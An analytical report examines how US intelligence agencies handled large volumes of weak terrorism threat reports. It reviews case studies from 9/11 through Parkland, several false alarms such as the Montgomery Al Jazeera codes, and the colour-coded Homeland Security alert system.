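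The CIA tried to stop Nolan from publishing the dissertation, although it contained nothing classified. The agency worried, among other things, that the public might not understand it. Nolan resigned and published it.

### Why keep a weak report?

These are all arguments for discarding more reports sooner. The risk is that a report that means little on its own can matter a great deal when combined with another, and an officer who discards it can't know what later reports will contain.

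Suppose that one in 10,000 of the people named in threat reports is planning an attack, and that a certain kind of suspicious report is twenty times as likely to turn up about a plotter as about anyone else. After n independent reports of this kind about the same person, the odds that he is a plotter are

(1 / 9,999) × 20ⁿ

After one report the chance is 0.2 percent, which is hardly worth an agent's time. After two it is about 4 percent, and after three it is 44 percent. If officers discard each report as it comes in because 0.2 percent is too low, they won't know that three came in.

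Stored reports also help analysts dismiss false ones. In a first-person account published by the Progressive Policy Institute, an analyst describes people who walk into an American embassy and name a relative as a terrorist. The analyst estimates that such sources are of poor or unknown quality 99 percent of the time, and some of them are pursuing a family quarrel over land. To check a claim, the analyst searches the NCTC's database for earlier reports on the accused relative, which helps only if those reports were kept.

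The odds rise this quickly only when the reports are independent. If one informant tells the same story to three agencies, they have three reports, but the chance is still 0.2 percent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst's choice between raising the alarm and waiting to learn more, and it distinguishes independent signals from correlated ones. Defensive forwarding makes them harder to tell apart, because the same claim can reach an analyst from several colleagues and look like confirmation.

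As reports accumulate, the number of coincidental matches between them also grows, and it grows faster than the number of reports. There are about 5 billion ways to pair up 100,000 reports and about 20 billion ways to pair up 200,000. If one pair in a million matches by chance, perhaps because two men have the same name, doubling the reports raises the number of false leads from 5,000 to 20,000.

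Travers (2009), a deputy director of the NCTC writing in a personal capacity, disliked the popular idea that analysts "connect the dots". In *Information Sharing, Dot Connecting and Intelligence Failures*, he explained that the dots in a child's puzzle are already numbered and all belong to the picture, whereas many of the dots in terrorism are lies, hearsay or bad memories. He had often seen "the wrong dots getting connected".

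Travers still wanted the government to keep and combine far more data. Terrorists leave traces when they travel, communicate or move money, but the records were in separate collections that no one in the government could search all together. He proposed that a central unit with powerful computers look for concrete links between people and events. He opposed using the computers to look for behaviour that merely resembled preparation for an attack, because that would produce too many false positives.

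Most other officials would have seen much less. Under his plan, analysts in each department would receive finished assessments and the reports relevant to their work, and the centres that monitor events around the clock would share only reports already in general circulation. An agency organised this way can keep a weak report for years, without asking hundreds of people to read it, until a second report makes it worth investigating.

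The plan's main drawback is that the records would include a lot about innocent Americans. Congress had already cut off funding for a similar Pentagon project, Total Information Awareness, after privacy objections. Travers thought lawyers and civil libertarians should sit beside the people processing the data. If the public still found the idea unacceptable, he wrote, they should reject it knowing that "lots of dots simply won't get connected".

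## Did the volume of reports cause attacks to be missed?

In the best-documented cases, the volume of reports contributed to some serious mistakes, but none shows that an attack succeeded because of it. Somebody had usually noticed the important report but did too little about it or failed to connect it with later ones, often for reasons that had little to do with the number of other reports.

Anyone who blames volume for a missed attack has to show that somebody overlooked or mishandled a relevant report, and that the same person would probably have done better with fewer reports. Inquiries can usually find the report and trace what people did with it. They have a much harder time establishing what a lighter load would have changed, and even a well-handled report might not have stopped the attack.

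### The summer of 2001

Reporting was already heavy before the threat matrix existed and Cheney made his remark. Between Bush's inauguration in January 2001 and 10 September, the President's Daily Brief carried more than 40 articles related to bin Laden. On 24 May alone, officials were dealing with reports of plots in Yemen and Italy and an anonymous caller's claim that a cell in Canada might attack the United States. Tenet said afterwards that "the system was blinking red".

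Senior officials took these reports seriously. They closed the embassy in Yemen, moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain, and worked with about twenty countries against al-Qaeda cells. But few of the reports gave a time, a target or a method, and most of them pointed to attacks overseas. Agencies inside the United States did much less, partly because nobody told them what to do.

All these warnings made officials more alert, but mainly to attacks abroad. The information that might have exposed the plot was in individual cases that more junior staff were handling.

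In early 2000, CIA officers learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, had an American visa, and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody added them to the State Department's watchlist until 24 August 2001. Four days later an FBI analyst asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar, but she marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days. The office gave it to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. A more experienced agent wanted to join the search, but the analyst wrongly told him that the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations kept him out. Even with fewer reports to read, the New York agents wouldn't have known what the CIA knew.

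A heavy workload in London does seem to have delayed a reply to the FBI. In August 2001 authorities in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a Frenchman with little flying experience who wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. FBI headquarters didn't think there was enough evidence to seek a warrant to search his laptop, so agents asked the British what they knew about him. The British had many other terrorism inquiries and did not make this one a priority. On 13 September they received intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan, and they sent it to the Americans the same day. If it had arrived in August, it would probably have settled the argument over the warrant.

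Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, later wished he had had 500 analysts looking at threats from bin Laden instead of two. Two analysts would have struggled even with far fewer reports, so the shortage of staff was at least as big a problem as the volume.

### The Fort Hood messages

The Fort Hood shooting best fits the complaint about volume. On 5 November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed thirteen people at the army base in Texas. Between December 2008 and June 2009 he had sent sixteen messages to Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical American preacher living in Yemen, and the FBI had read them all. Robert Mueller, still the FBI's director, asked William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, to examine how the bureau had handled the messages.

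According to the William H. Webster Commission, an agent and an analyst in San Diego reviewed the material the FBI collected on Aulaqi. While Hasan was writing to him, they read an average of 65 to 70 documents each working day, and as many as 132 a day in the busiest periods. The agent spent about three hours a day on this work, and the analyst spent about 40 percent of his time on the case. The analyst described the information as a "crushing volume."

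On an average day, the load was heavy but manageable. The commissioners cite a research project in which volunteers, mostly law students, judged about 21.5 documents an hour. At that speed, one person could read 68 documents in a little over three hours, about as long as the agent spent, and 132 documents in a little over six. The two men could divide the reading, though sometimes both read everything. They also had to make several decisions about each document, such as whether it needed translating. They still had far more time per document than the CIA analyst who remembered receiving a thousand e-mails a day.

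The analyst and the agent did not miss Hasan's first message. On 17 December 2008 he asked Aulaqi whether Muslim soldiers who had killed fellow American soldiers would count as martyrs. The analyst showed the message to the agent, who asked military investigators working with the FBI whether the sender was in the armed forces. By 19 December one of the investigators had checked and found nobody of that name. A second search on 7 January 2009 identified Hasan, and the agent sent a lead to the FBI's Washington field office the same day.

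One mistake at this stage had nothing to do with volume. A military record listed Hasan as a "Comm Officer", short for commissioned officer, but an investigator took it to mean communications officer. The agent feared that Hasan might be able to read intelligence reports, so he decided not to circulate one about him.

Volume probably did some harm after the San Diego team sent the lead. In the next seven weeks, the team read at least 3,000 documents, including messages in which Hasan offered Aulaqi financial help and two replies from Aulaqi. They did not connect these messages with the officer they had reported in January. Their database could not automatically link a new message with an old one, so the agent relied on his memory and notes, and a name is much harder to recognise after thousands of other documents. The analyst kept a spreadsheet of addresses but had not added Hasan's.

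Winter, the commission's deputy chair, made this point to Congress in *Lessons from Fort Hood* (2012). He said the two men had to review each message in isolation, among nearly 8,000 documents in six months, which "discouraged reflection, connectivity, and retrospective review and analysis." Volume and workload were two of the nine reasons he gave why the FBI's system could not be relied on to identify and manage such messages correctly. The others included slow computers, poor training and the ambiguity of language.

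An entry in the spreadsheet or an occasional search for Hasan's name might have prevented the problem, even if the team had read just as much. But searches could miss messages. When the commissioners later searched the full text of the database for his e-mail address, they did not find the messages he had sent through Aulaqi's website, because the software did not recognise an address enclosed in angle brackets. A different kind of search found them.

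The agent also made some doubtful judgements. On 31 May 2009 Hasan described an argument for suicide bombing and wrote that its logic "seems to make sense to me". The agent marked the message as of no interest because he thought Hasan was reporting someone else's opinion. The commissioners doubted this decision in hindsight, but felt they could not judge it without seeing the nearly 20,000 other documents the team had reviewed. Reviewers with modest workloads make such errors too. The volunteers in the research project had only 500 documents each but agreed with earlier reviewers just 71 percent of the time.

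### Four hours in Washington

The Washington office took nearly five months to start work on the lead and then spent four hours on it. A supervisor assigned it after about fifty days, possibly in part because the office was concerned with threats to Obama's inauguration. The officer who received it, a Defense Department investigator attached to the FBI, first read it ninety days later, on the last day informal policy allowed.

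The officer looked at Hasan's electronic personnel file, which praised his research on Islam and military service, and concluded that the messages were part of that research. He had no access to files at Walter Reed, the army hospital where Hasan worked, which showed that Hasan's superiors had put him on probation. He also didn't know that the database containing the messages existed. He and his supervisor decided against interviewing Hasan because they feared an interview might expose the investigation of Aulaqi and damage Hasan's career.

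The San Diego agent thought this work was "slim" and had a colleague ask about it. But each office believed the other was responsible for Hasan, and neither did anything more.

It's unclear whether the Washington officer was too busy to do better. At the start of its chapter on the Washington inquiry, the William H. Webster Commission puts workload first among the main reasons the inquiry was late, incomplete and rushed. But a few pages later it writes, "We cannot assess the role that workload played in the assessment." Winter repeated the first statement in his testimony but not the second. The published report blacks out the number of leads per squad member, so outsiders can't check how heavy the workload was.

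A heavy caseload could well explain the delays, but not why an officer on a counterterrorism squad had never heard of an important database, or why two offices each left the other to investigate Hasan. The delay also meant that a search could have found more evidence, but nobody took advantage of this. On 7 January, when San Diego sent the lead, a search would have found only the two messages in the lead. By 27 May it could have found twelve more from Hasan, as well as Aulaqi's two replies.

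The supervisor said afterwards that he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen them all. It is uncertain whether that would have prevented the shooting. The commissioners found nothing in the FBI's records to suggest that Hasan was about to commit violence, and concluded that monitoring his e-mail in the final weeks would not have revealed any such evidence.

None of the Webster Commission's eighteen recommendations was to collect or read fewer messages. Giuliano (2012), responding for the FBI in *The Report of the William Webster Commission on the FBI, Counterterrorism Intelligence*, told Congress that the bureau had set deadlines for leads, made database training compulsory for officers from other agencies, and introduced software that could search many databases at once. These changes help an office handle a large number of reports, but they would have been worth making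 even with far fewer.

### The Christmas Day bomb

On Christmas Day 2009, seven weeks after the Fort Hood shooting, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it approached Detroit. Like Hasan, he had been in contact with Aulaqi. emptywheel's *It's Not Just Whether Nidal Hasan's Emails Stuck Out* suggests that the volume of intercepted messages may have hidden both men's plans.

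American intelligence had been picking up traces of Abdulmutallab since early August, when he arrived in Yemen. A senior official later told reporters that the intercepts contained "bits and pieces" about where he was and what he planned, but had not all seemed related at first. Some of the intercepts may have gone to the San Diego team that had read Hasan's messages.

The team's workload was growing faster than emptywheel realised. The post describes a small increase, from 65–70 documents a day to 70–75, but the second figure is an average over the whole investigation, so it understates the recent rise. The William H. Webster Commission counted more than 20,000 documents up to mid-June 2009, or 1,375 a month, and more than 29,000 up to 5 November. The team must therefore have read about 9,000 in roughly the last four and a half months, or nearly 2,000 a month. This was about 40 percent more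 than the earlier monthly rate, and the increase came as the first intercepts about Abdulmutallab were arriving.

This makes it more plausible that volume played a part, but does not prove that it did. emptywheel acknowledges that the NSA may not have shared all its intercepts with San Diego. Some of the intercepts needed translating, and Aulaqi was taking steps to hide his contacts.

The FBI had also underestimated Aulaqi. According to Winter, the San Diego team suspected that he wanted to do more than preach, but the Washington office saw him as merely inspirational, and the bureau fully understood his ambitions only after the attempted bombing. An analyst who thinks a man is only a preacher may see little danger in his correspondence, even with enough time to read it all.

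### Suspects the FBI had already checked

Hasan was one of several attackers whom the FBI had noticed and then dismissed. The Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Identify Homegrown Violent Extremists* (2020) lists six attacks between 2009 and 2017 by people the bureau had already assessed or investigated.

The FBI opened an assessment of Tamerlan Tsarnaev in March 2011 and closed it that June after finding no link to terrorism. In April 2013, he and his younger brother bombed the Boston Marathon. The inspectors general of several agencies reviewed the case in 2014 and found that the agent had skipped some database searches, had not asked Tsarnaev or his parents about any plans to travel to Russia, and had not interviewed his wife or a former girlfriend. The Justice Department's inspector general could not say whether any of these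 steps would have revealed more.

The agent set up an alert in case Tsarnaev went abroad. Tsarnaev later travelled to Russia, but the agent may never have received the alert. He told the inspectors that he would not have acted on it anyway, because he had already closed the assessment, though his supervisors thought the trip deserved investigation. A lighter caseload might have made the agent more thorough in 2011, but his answer about the alert suggests he considered the matter finished, not that he was short of time.

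The later cases are similar. The FBI closed an investigation of Elton Simpson in November 2014. New information about him reached Guardian, the bureau's threat database, but agents did not think it showed a significant threat. The FBI reopened the investigation in March 2015 but did not assess his roommate, who also showed signs of radical behaviour. The two men attacked in Garland, Texas, that May. An internal review called the neglected report a missed opportunity to avert the attack.

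The FBI had also spent ten months investigating Omar Mateen before concluding that the information against him was unfounded. In June 2016 he killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. FBI inspectors found that the agent on the case had little formal counterterrorism training and also worked on criminal matters. Divided duties can leave an agent short of time, but the FBI did not overlook the information about Mateen.

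In the earlier calculations, an overloaded agency failed because it never investigated most of the real reports. Here, agents did look into these men to some extent, and reached a conclusion that was wrong, or perhaps right at the time. People can turn to violence after a case is closed, so there may have been little to find in 2011 or 2013.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General counts more than twenty attacks since 2001 by homegrown extremists inspired by foreign jihadist groups. If the FBI had looked at the attackers beforehand in only about six of these cases, it may have had too little information about most of the others, rather than too much. Some reports could also have been lost before they reached the assessment stage.

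The FBI received two reports about the gunman before the February 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, which was not a terrorist attack. It assessed the first and found no link to terrorism. Staff on the public tip line decided that the second, a call, had no value and never sent it to a field office. The auditors do not give the tip line's workload, so it is impossible to tell whether staff would have judged the call differently on a quieter day.

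### Six percent of closed assessments

In January 2017 Esteban Santiago killed five people at Fort Lauderdale airport, less than two months after the FBI closed an assessment of him. The bureau's deputy director then ordered field offices to review their threat assessments closed between 2014 and 2016. The field offices and headquarters staff found that 6 percent needed more work. Common failings included not interviewing the subject and making too few database checks.

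Field offices then left nearly 40 percent of these deficient cases unaddressed for 18 months. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General discovered the problem when it visited two of the offices. Of every 1,000 closed assessments, about 60 were deficient and 24 of those were neglected. When the FBI reexamined the neglected cases, it decided that two-thirds of them, or 16 of every 1,000 closed assessments, did need more investigation, and some led to new investigations.

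The real share of deficient assessments may have been higher, because field offices mostly checked their own work. Managers at headquarters had to check a sample of at least 10 percent, but they could choose the cases, and one told the auditors that he had picked "easy" and "less complex" ones.

Field staff complained that it was onerous to review old cases while keeping up with new ones, and the auditors accepted that this workload might have contributed to the neglect. But other offices did the same work fully and on time. When the auditors asked why some offices had failed, headquarters officials said that they did not know and that there was no need to find out.

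The audit also contains the most direct official evidence of signal degradation, in which people become less likely to notice and act on a real threat because the warnings are too numerous or too alike. In 2016 an internal FBI review found "investigative desensitization" in field offices. Agents had become less responsive because many of the reports they assessed were hoaxes or malicious accusations, or involved people with mental health problems.

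Agents can't safely dismiss this last group, since the FBI estimated in 2018 that 31 percent of terrorists who acted alone had a documented history of mental illness. The FBI had recognised Santiago's illness before his attack. Agents responded, and local police took him to a psychiatric hospital. The auditors do not link desensitisation to a particular missed attack or say how the FBI measured it. But desensitisation fits the laboratory finding that people search less carefully when they keep finding nothing.

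Between 2015 and 2018, while it was dealing with all these reports, the FBI arrested 65 people who had allegedly planned attacks in the United States. One of them, Alexander Ciccolo, intended to set off pressure-cooker bombs in a crowded place such as a college cafeteria. The auditors don't say how many of these cases began with a report in Guardian, or how many of the plans would have succeeded. Still, the number of reports did not stop agents from finding dangerous people. The bureau also had 63 percent more field agents working on homegrown extremism in 2017 than in 2013, and more than twice as many analysts.

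### How much was due to volume?

| Case | Relevant information beforehand? | What went wrong | Role of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 | Yes, about two hijackers and Moussaoui | Agencies did not share what they knew, and the search for the hijackers began too late | Minor, though a heavy workload may have delayed British help |
| Fort Hood, 2009 | Yes, and the FBI noticed it at once | The FBI did not link later messages, and its inquiry was late and thin | Contributed to the unlinked messages and probably to the delays |
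| Christmas Day bomb, 2009 | Yes, in fragments | Nobody connected the fragments in time | Plausible but unproven |
| Boston, 2013 | Yes | The agent skipped checks, and nobody followed up Tsarnaev's trip to Russia | No evidence of any |
| Garland, 2015 | Yes | Agents misjudged a new report about a former suspect | Not shown |
| Orlando, 2016 | Yes | The FBI closed a long investigation | Not shown, though the agent had other duties |
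| Parkland, 2018 | Yes, twice | Tip line staff discarded the second report | Possible, but their workload is unknown |

These cases probably make the FBI look worse at handling reports than it was. Each inquiry began with an attack and worked back to the mistakes. A day when the San Diego team read 132 documents and handled every one correctly would not have led to an inquiry. Wohlstetter's point about Pearl Harbor also applies, because investigators already knew which name mattered.

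But missed reports can also be undercounted. After an attack, investigators search the files for the attacker's name and usually find any report that agencies overlooked. Nobody makes that search if a plotter gives up or his bomb fails to go off in private, so agencies could have lost many reports about such people without anyone knowing.

The FBI could test the effect of volume more directly by comparing its own offices. If overload causes mistakes, offices with more reports per agent should have a larger share of deficient assessments, and each office should do worse in its busiest months. The bureau's review of assessments from 2014 to 2016 produced most of the information needed. But the annual number of reports, the number of agents and the number of deficient assessments are blacked out in the published audit, so nobody outside the government can make the comparison.

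## What happened when weak reports were acted on or made public?

In four well-known cases between 2001 and 2004, American officials responded to reports that turned out to be false or unsupported, and the harm depended mostly on the response. A secret search for a nuclear bomb in New York disturbed hardly anyone. A contractor's claim to have found codes in television broadcasts led the government to stop almost thirty flights. Public warnings were easy to issue, but people seem to have taken less notice of them as the warnings continued.

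### A nuclear bomb in New York

On 11 October 2001, Tenet told Bush at his morning briefing that al-Qaeda might have a ten-kiloton nuclear bomb, apparently stolen from Russia. The report came from a CIA source code-named Dragonfire. Graham Allison, a Harvard professor who writes about nuclear terrorism, gives this account in YaleGlobal Online's *Time to Bury a Dangerous Legacy* and adds that Dragonfire said the bomb was already in New York City. According to an earlier account, Time's *Can We Stop The Next Attack?*, terrorists were still planning to smuggle it in.

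Intelligence officials considered Dragonfire's reliability "undetermined". But his story matched an earlier report that a Russian general had said his forces were missing a ten-kiloton device. Allison wrote in *Ban Their Bomb*, in the Financial Times, that the CIA had no independent confirmation of Dragonfire's report but no reason to dismiss it. The match may have been weaker evidence than it seemed, since Dragonfire or his informants could have heard the general's story.

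Bush sent nuclear experts to search New York for a possible al-Qaeda bomb. He also sent Cheney and other officials out of Washington, according to a column by Nicholas Kristof that ArtsJournal (2004) quotes. If so, Cheney had already had to plan around that threat when he heard about the Pakistani scientists a month later.

After weeks of investigation, officials concluded that the report was false, a government official told the New York Times reporter McFadden (*Tip on Nuclear Attack Risk was Kept from New Yorkers*). The official did not explain how they had ruled it out. The search probably cost little. AFP (2002) reported that the government had also deployed hundreds of radiation sensors at borders and around Washington in the preceding months. It isn't clear that the deployment was connected to Dragonfire, and the sensors would have been useful anyway.

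To avoid a panic, nobody told Mayor Rudolph Giuliani, the New York police or even senior FBI officials about the reported bomb. Bernard Kerik, the police commissioner at the time, called this "appalling" when he found out. He had a point, because his officers might have noticed something that a small federal team missed. But Time estimated that a ten-kiloton bomb in Lower Manhattan would kill 100,000 people. There was no bomb, and announcing such a threat a month after the September 11 attacks could have got people killed as they fled.

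### Malls, banks and supermarkets

In March 2002 Pakistani and American agents captured Abu Zubaydah, whom the Bush administration described as one of al-Qaeda's most senior men. The next month the FBI warned banks in the north-eastern states of a possible attack, without naming a bank or date. Warnings about shopping malls and supermarkets followed.

Suskind traces these warnings to Zubaydah's interrogation. In his account, interrogators put the wounded prisoner under duress, and he named one kind of target after another, including water systems, nuclear plants and apartment buildings. Federal agents and local police then rushed to guard them. Nobody could check such claims properly, because the United States has tens of thousands of banks and supermarkets and Zubaydah had not said which ones to watch. No wave of attacks on these targets followed. There seems to be no public estimate of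 what the guarding cost.

Suskind portrays Zubaydah as a mentally ill man who arranged travel for militants and knew little about operations. Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, rejected that account. The government later moved partway towards Suskind's view, telling a court that it was not relying on a claim that Zubaydah had belonged to al-Qaeda. But an official who ignored everything Zubaydah said would have missed the correct information he gave interrogators that spring, including that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed had planned the September 11 attacks.

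The CIA did not start waterboarding Zubaydah until August 2002, so waterboarding cannot explain the warnings in April. He may have been under other kinds of pressure by then, such as sleep deprivation, or he may have been guessing, boasting or trying to frighten people.

A similar case the following winter shows more clearly the order in which officials acted. In February 2003 the government raised the national alert level, partly because a captured al-Qaeda member had described a plan to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material, in Washington, New York or Florida. Ross, Tepper and Rackmill (2003), in *False Alarm?*, reported for ABC News that within a week two senior law enforcement officials were saying he had made it up. The FBI gave him a polygraph test only after the level had gone up, according to *ABC News* (2003), Democracy Now!'s summary of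 the story. A polygraph is a poor test of honesty, but the decision to use one suggests that the agencies had questions about the man that they could have asked him a few days earlier.

### Flight numbers on Al Jazeera

On 21 December 2003 Tom Ridge, the Secretary of Homeland Security, raised the alert level again, citing credible sources. Over the following weeks airlines cancelled almost 30 international flights, including some by Air France, British Airways, Continental and Aeroméxico. In Las Vegas, the FBI cancelled some agents' holidays, hotels and the airport added security, and officers searched vehicles at random at the Hoover Dam, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevadan's bogus data sparked terror alert*.

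The flight numbers came from Dennis Montgomery, a software developer in Reno, Nevada. He had tried to sell his software to Hollywood for colouring old films and to casinos for catching cheats. By 2003 he claimed it could find al-Qaeda messages hidden in the broadcasts of Al Jazeera, the Qatari news channel. The journalist James Risen gave the fullest account of what happened next, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarises in *Montgomery v. Risen et al* (2016). The software produced strings such as "AF", "AA" or "UA" followed by digits, which CIA officials took for Air France, American and United flights. Other numbers looked like map coordinates. Donald Kerr, who ran the CIA's science and technology directorate, believed in the codes and persuaded Tenet to take them seriously. Tenet hurried to Bush, who ordered the flights grounded.

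Some of the coordinates pointed to the White House and the Space Needle in Seattle, but others pointed to Tappahannock, a tiny town in Virginia, which should have made people suspicious. Myers and Roston (2005), in *Bogus analysis led to terror alert in Dec. 2003*, reported that senior officers in the CIA's clandestine service and its Counterterrorism Center thought the theory implausible. But the agency kept the analysis so secret that few people who could have challenged it knew about it. Roston said in Democracy Now!'s *The Man Who Conned the Pentagon* (2009) that perhaps a handful of people at the CIA knew about Montgomery. Other officials saw the flight numbers without learning where they came from, much as readers of the threat matrix saw the Philippine blackmail threat without learning about the cartoon laugh that came with it.

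After its national airline had to cancel several flights, the French government eventually made the CIA reveal its source. A French technology company then ran a test that the CIA could presumably have requested before Christmas. It found that the broadcasts had too few pixels to hold the hidden codes.

A former senior CIA official told Risen that a White House meeting in the week after Christmas included a "brief but serious discussion" of shooting down airliners over the Atlantic. If this one person's recollection is right, officials considered killing airline passengers because of a pattern that a contractor said he had found in a news broadcast.

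Ridge later confirmed to Myers and Roston that there had been no secret messages, and said there was no evidence that terrorists had been plotting against aviation at the time. He still thought that he had been right to raise the threat level and that the airlines had been right to cancel the flights. He called the analysis "bizarre" but said that was perhaps a reason to worry about it, "because you hadn't seen it before." By that reasoning, the stranger a report is, the more attention it deserves, which would help people who fabricate reports.

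Ridge's better argument was that the codes were not the only evidence. There had been a terrorist attack in Saudi Arabia, and Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, recalled "a massive amount of chatter" in the days before Christmas, according to the History News Network's *The Time U.S. Spies Thought Al Qaeda Was Ready to Nuke D.C.* This evidence could justify extra guards and a higher alert level, but it did not point to particular flights, and Roston says Montgomery was the reason those flights did not leave. James Bamford, who writes about intelligence, told NBC that the CIA was right to consider the theory but should have judged the intelligence against "what your actions are going to be", which is also the main lesson of the cost calculations for the one percent doctrine.

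Montgomery denies that he committed fraud. He says that his software worked and that the CIA came to him with the idea of analysing Al Jazeera. He sued Risen for defamation and lost. In FindLaw's *Dennis L. Montgomery v. James Risen, et al*, the appeal court held that Montgomery had to prove Risen's statements false and had produced virtually no evidence that the software worked. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether he had deceived anyone. John Brennan, who had run the Terrorist Threat Integration Center in 2003, later told the Senate that officials had found the technology "not to be a source of accurate information."

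According to Risen, the CIA never investigated how it had come to believe the codes, and it told the Pentagon so little that Montgomery kept his contracts there. Daub (2014) reports in *How a Reno casino con man duped the CIA* that Montgomery was still working for the government well into Obama's presidency.

### "90 percent" complete

On 26 May 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft said that credible intelligence from multiple sources showed that al-Qaeda planned to attack the United States in the next few months. He added that just after New Year al-Qaeda had declared its preparations 70 percent complete (CNN, 2004). After the Madrid train bombings of 11 March, a spokesman for the group put the figure at 90 percent.

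The two figures were therefore al-Qaeda's own boasts, which Ashcroft repeated alongside the intelligence. They described how far the preparations had supposedly got, but a listener could easily mistake "90 percent" for the chance of an attack. Taken literally, the boasts meant that the group had completed 20 percent of its preparations in about ten weeks. At that rate, it would have finished the last 10 percent in mid-April, about six weeks before Ashcroft spoke.

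Attorney General Ashcroft warned that al-Qaeda intended to "hit the United States hard." He acknowledged that the intelligence did not show where, when or how the attack would come, RFE/RL reported. He announced a task force for the summer and released the names and photographs of seven suspects. Six of them had been on wanted lists before, according to Democracy Now!'s *Ashcroft Warns Of New Attacks in U.S* (2004). Despite the warning, the government did not plan to raise the alert level, according to Dawn's *US sees threat of big Al Qaeda attack*.

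The White House (2004) defended the warning the same day with the familiar argument that the government has to be right every time and terrorists only once. Two days later, Ashcroft and Ridge repeated the warning in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement of Attorney General John Ashcroft and Homeland Security Secretary* (2004), which listed the summer's national celebrations, international meetings and election campaign as possible targets.

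No attack followed that summer or autumn. NBC News' *As inauguration nears, terror warnings drop* later reported that an important CIA informer, whose information had helped raise the alarms earlier in 2004, had been lying. NBC did not explicitly link him to Ashcroft's announcement, and Ashcroft had claimed several sources, so it is fairer to call the warning unsupported than false. The warning did little direct harm, mostly by taking up the task force's time and causing some public anxiety.

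### Five colours

The alert level that did not change in May 2004 was part of the Homeland Security Advisory System, which Ridge had announced in March 2002. Its five levels were green (low risk), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). In the months after the September 11 attacks, people had complained that official warnings were too vague, and Ridge hoped the system would make them more consistent.

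The political scientists Shapiro and Cohen wrote the most detailed study of the colour-coded alert system, *Color Bind* (2007). They found that its designers had planned it with some care. Federal agencies and local governments would have a year to propose what they would do at each level. The Homeland Security Council, made up of the President and senior officials, would then choose whichever level would trigger the actions it wanted. But the agencies and local governments had more urgent work and never wrote these proposals, and the system came into use without them.

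The directive that set up the system did not define what made a risk "high" or "severe", although an earlier federal plan had described the intelligence that would trigger each of its levels. The directive also combined the probability of an attack with its likely severity, so a remote chance of a nuclear explosion and a strong chance of a small bomb could both be rated orange, even though a police chief would want to respond to them very differently.

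The threat level never fell below yellow. By mid-2007 the government had raised it to orange eight times, at first for the whole country and later for particular industries or cities. It rose to red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after British police broke up a plot there.

Officials sometimes set the colour-coded alert level for reasons other than the threat. In February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, the administration lowered the level to yellow so that it could raise it back to orange when the war began. An official explained that the administration wanted to avoid a red alert, which would shut public buildings and might cause panic. That September the Department of Homeland Security decided to raise the level only for "credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil", a standard that Ashcroft's warning the next May would not have met. After the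 London bombings of July 2005, the department raised the level for public transport, although the new secretary, Michael Chertoff, said there was no specific, credible information about an attack in the United States. A month later the department lowered the level for lack of a specific threat.

Most people had very little to do when the colour-coded alert level changed. One notice to businesses, in May 2003, suggested installing caller ID. During the Christmas alert that year, officials told the public to travel and carry on as usual, and a critic asked Congress why nobody needed to change their behaviour if the threat was serious. Government agencies were confused too. In two large national exercises, in 2003 and 2005, participants were unsure what to do at red. One state decided to guard its bankruptcy courts in case the economic damage from a red alert led angry farmers to attack them.

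### Did people stop listening?

An alert works only if people believe it enough to do something costly. Shapiro and Cohen set out the reasoning with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) / P(alert)

Suppose people think there is a one percent chance of an attack in any month. They believe the government would raise the alert level before 80 percent of attacks and in 5 percent of the months when no attack is coming. After an alert, they should put the chance of an attack at about 14 percent. If several alerts pass without an attack and convince them that the government raises the level in 20 percent of safe months, they should put the chance at only about 4 percent after the next alert.

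A national alert also leaves each place to work out its own share of the danger. If 50 cities are equally likely targets, a 4 percent risk for the country is a 0.08 percent risk for each city. If the alert names only three cities, each city's risk is 1.3 percent. A more specific alert can therefore make up for some lost trust, as the government tried to do in August 2004 when it limited an orange alert to financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington.

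Shapiro and Cohen gathered several polls on the alert system. In March 2003, 73 percent of people could name the current level. In polls from 2003 and early 2004, 57 percent thought the system gave useful information, and 9 percent had changed their daily routine because of an alert. By August 2004, during an election campaign, about 40 percent thought the government raised the level at least partly for political reasons. They had some grounds for suspicion, because one study found that Bush's approval rating rose by nearly 3 percent after major terror warnings. Ridge recalled in 2005 that others had sometimes pushed hard to raise the level when he saw little reason to.

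These polls show that many people distrusted the system, but not that repeated alerts caused the distrust. The pollsters asked different questions of different people, and nobody followed the same group from one alert to the next. Few people reported changing their routines, which isn't surprising, since officials were telling them to carry on as normal.

There is better evidence that local officials did less as the alerts went on, although Shapiro and Cohen themselves call it anecdotal. Phoenix police put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but did nothing comparable for later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert but stayed at yellow for later ones because they gave no specific information. Loss of trust probably played a part in such decisions, but so did money. The federal government reimbursed only some of the extra costs, and only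 in some places, so officials in a town with no obvious target had good reason to save on overtime even if they believed every warning.

Shapiro and Cohen still credited the alert system with giving federal and local planners a common vocabulary. They proposed that the government keep the colours but agree in advance with states and industries on specific measures for each alert, such as doubling the guards at certain factories. They would also agree on how strong the intelligence had to be before the government requested those measures. A factory manager who received a request would then know roughly how serious the threat was without seeing any secret intelligence.

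The government kept the colour-coded threat levels after the public had given up on them. Janet Napolitano, Obama's first Secretary of Homeland Security, ordered a review in 2009. The Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force reported that at best people were indifferent to the system and at worst there was "a disturbing lack of public confidence" in it. According to Security Debrief, task force members disagreed about whether to keep the colours. Air travellers were still hearing that the threat level was orange in late 2010, when Carafano and Zuckerman (2010), in *The Current Threat Level*, welcomed the plan to abolish the system.

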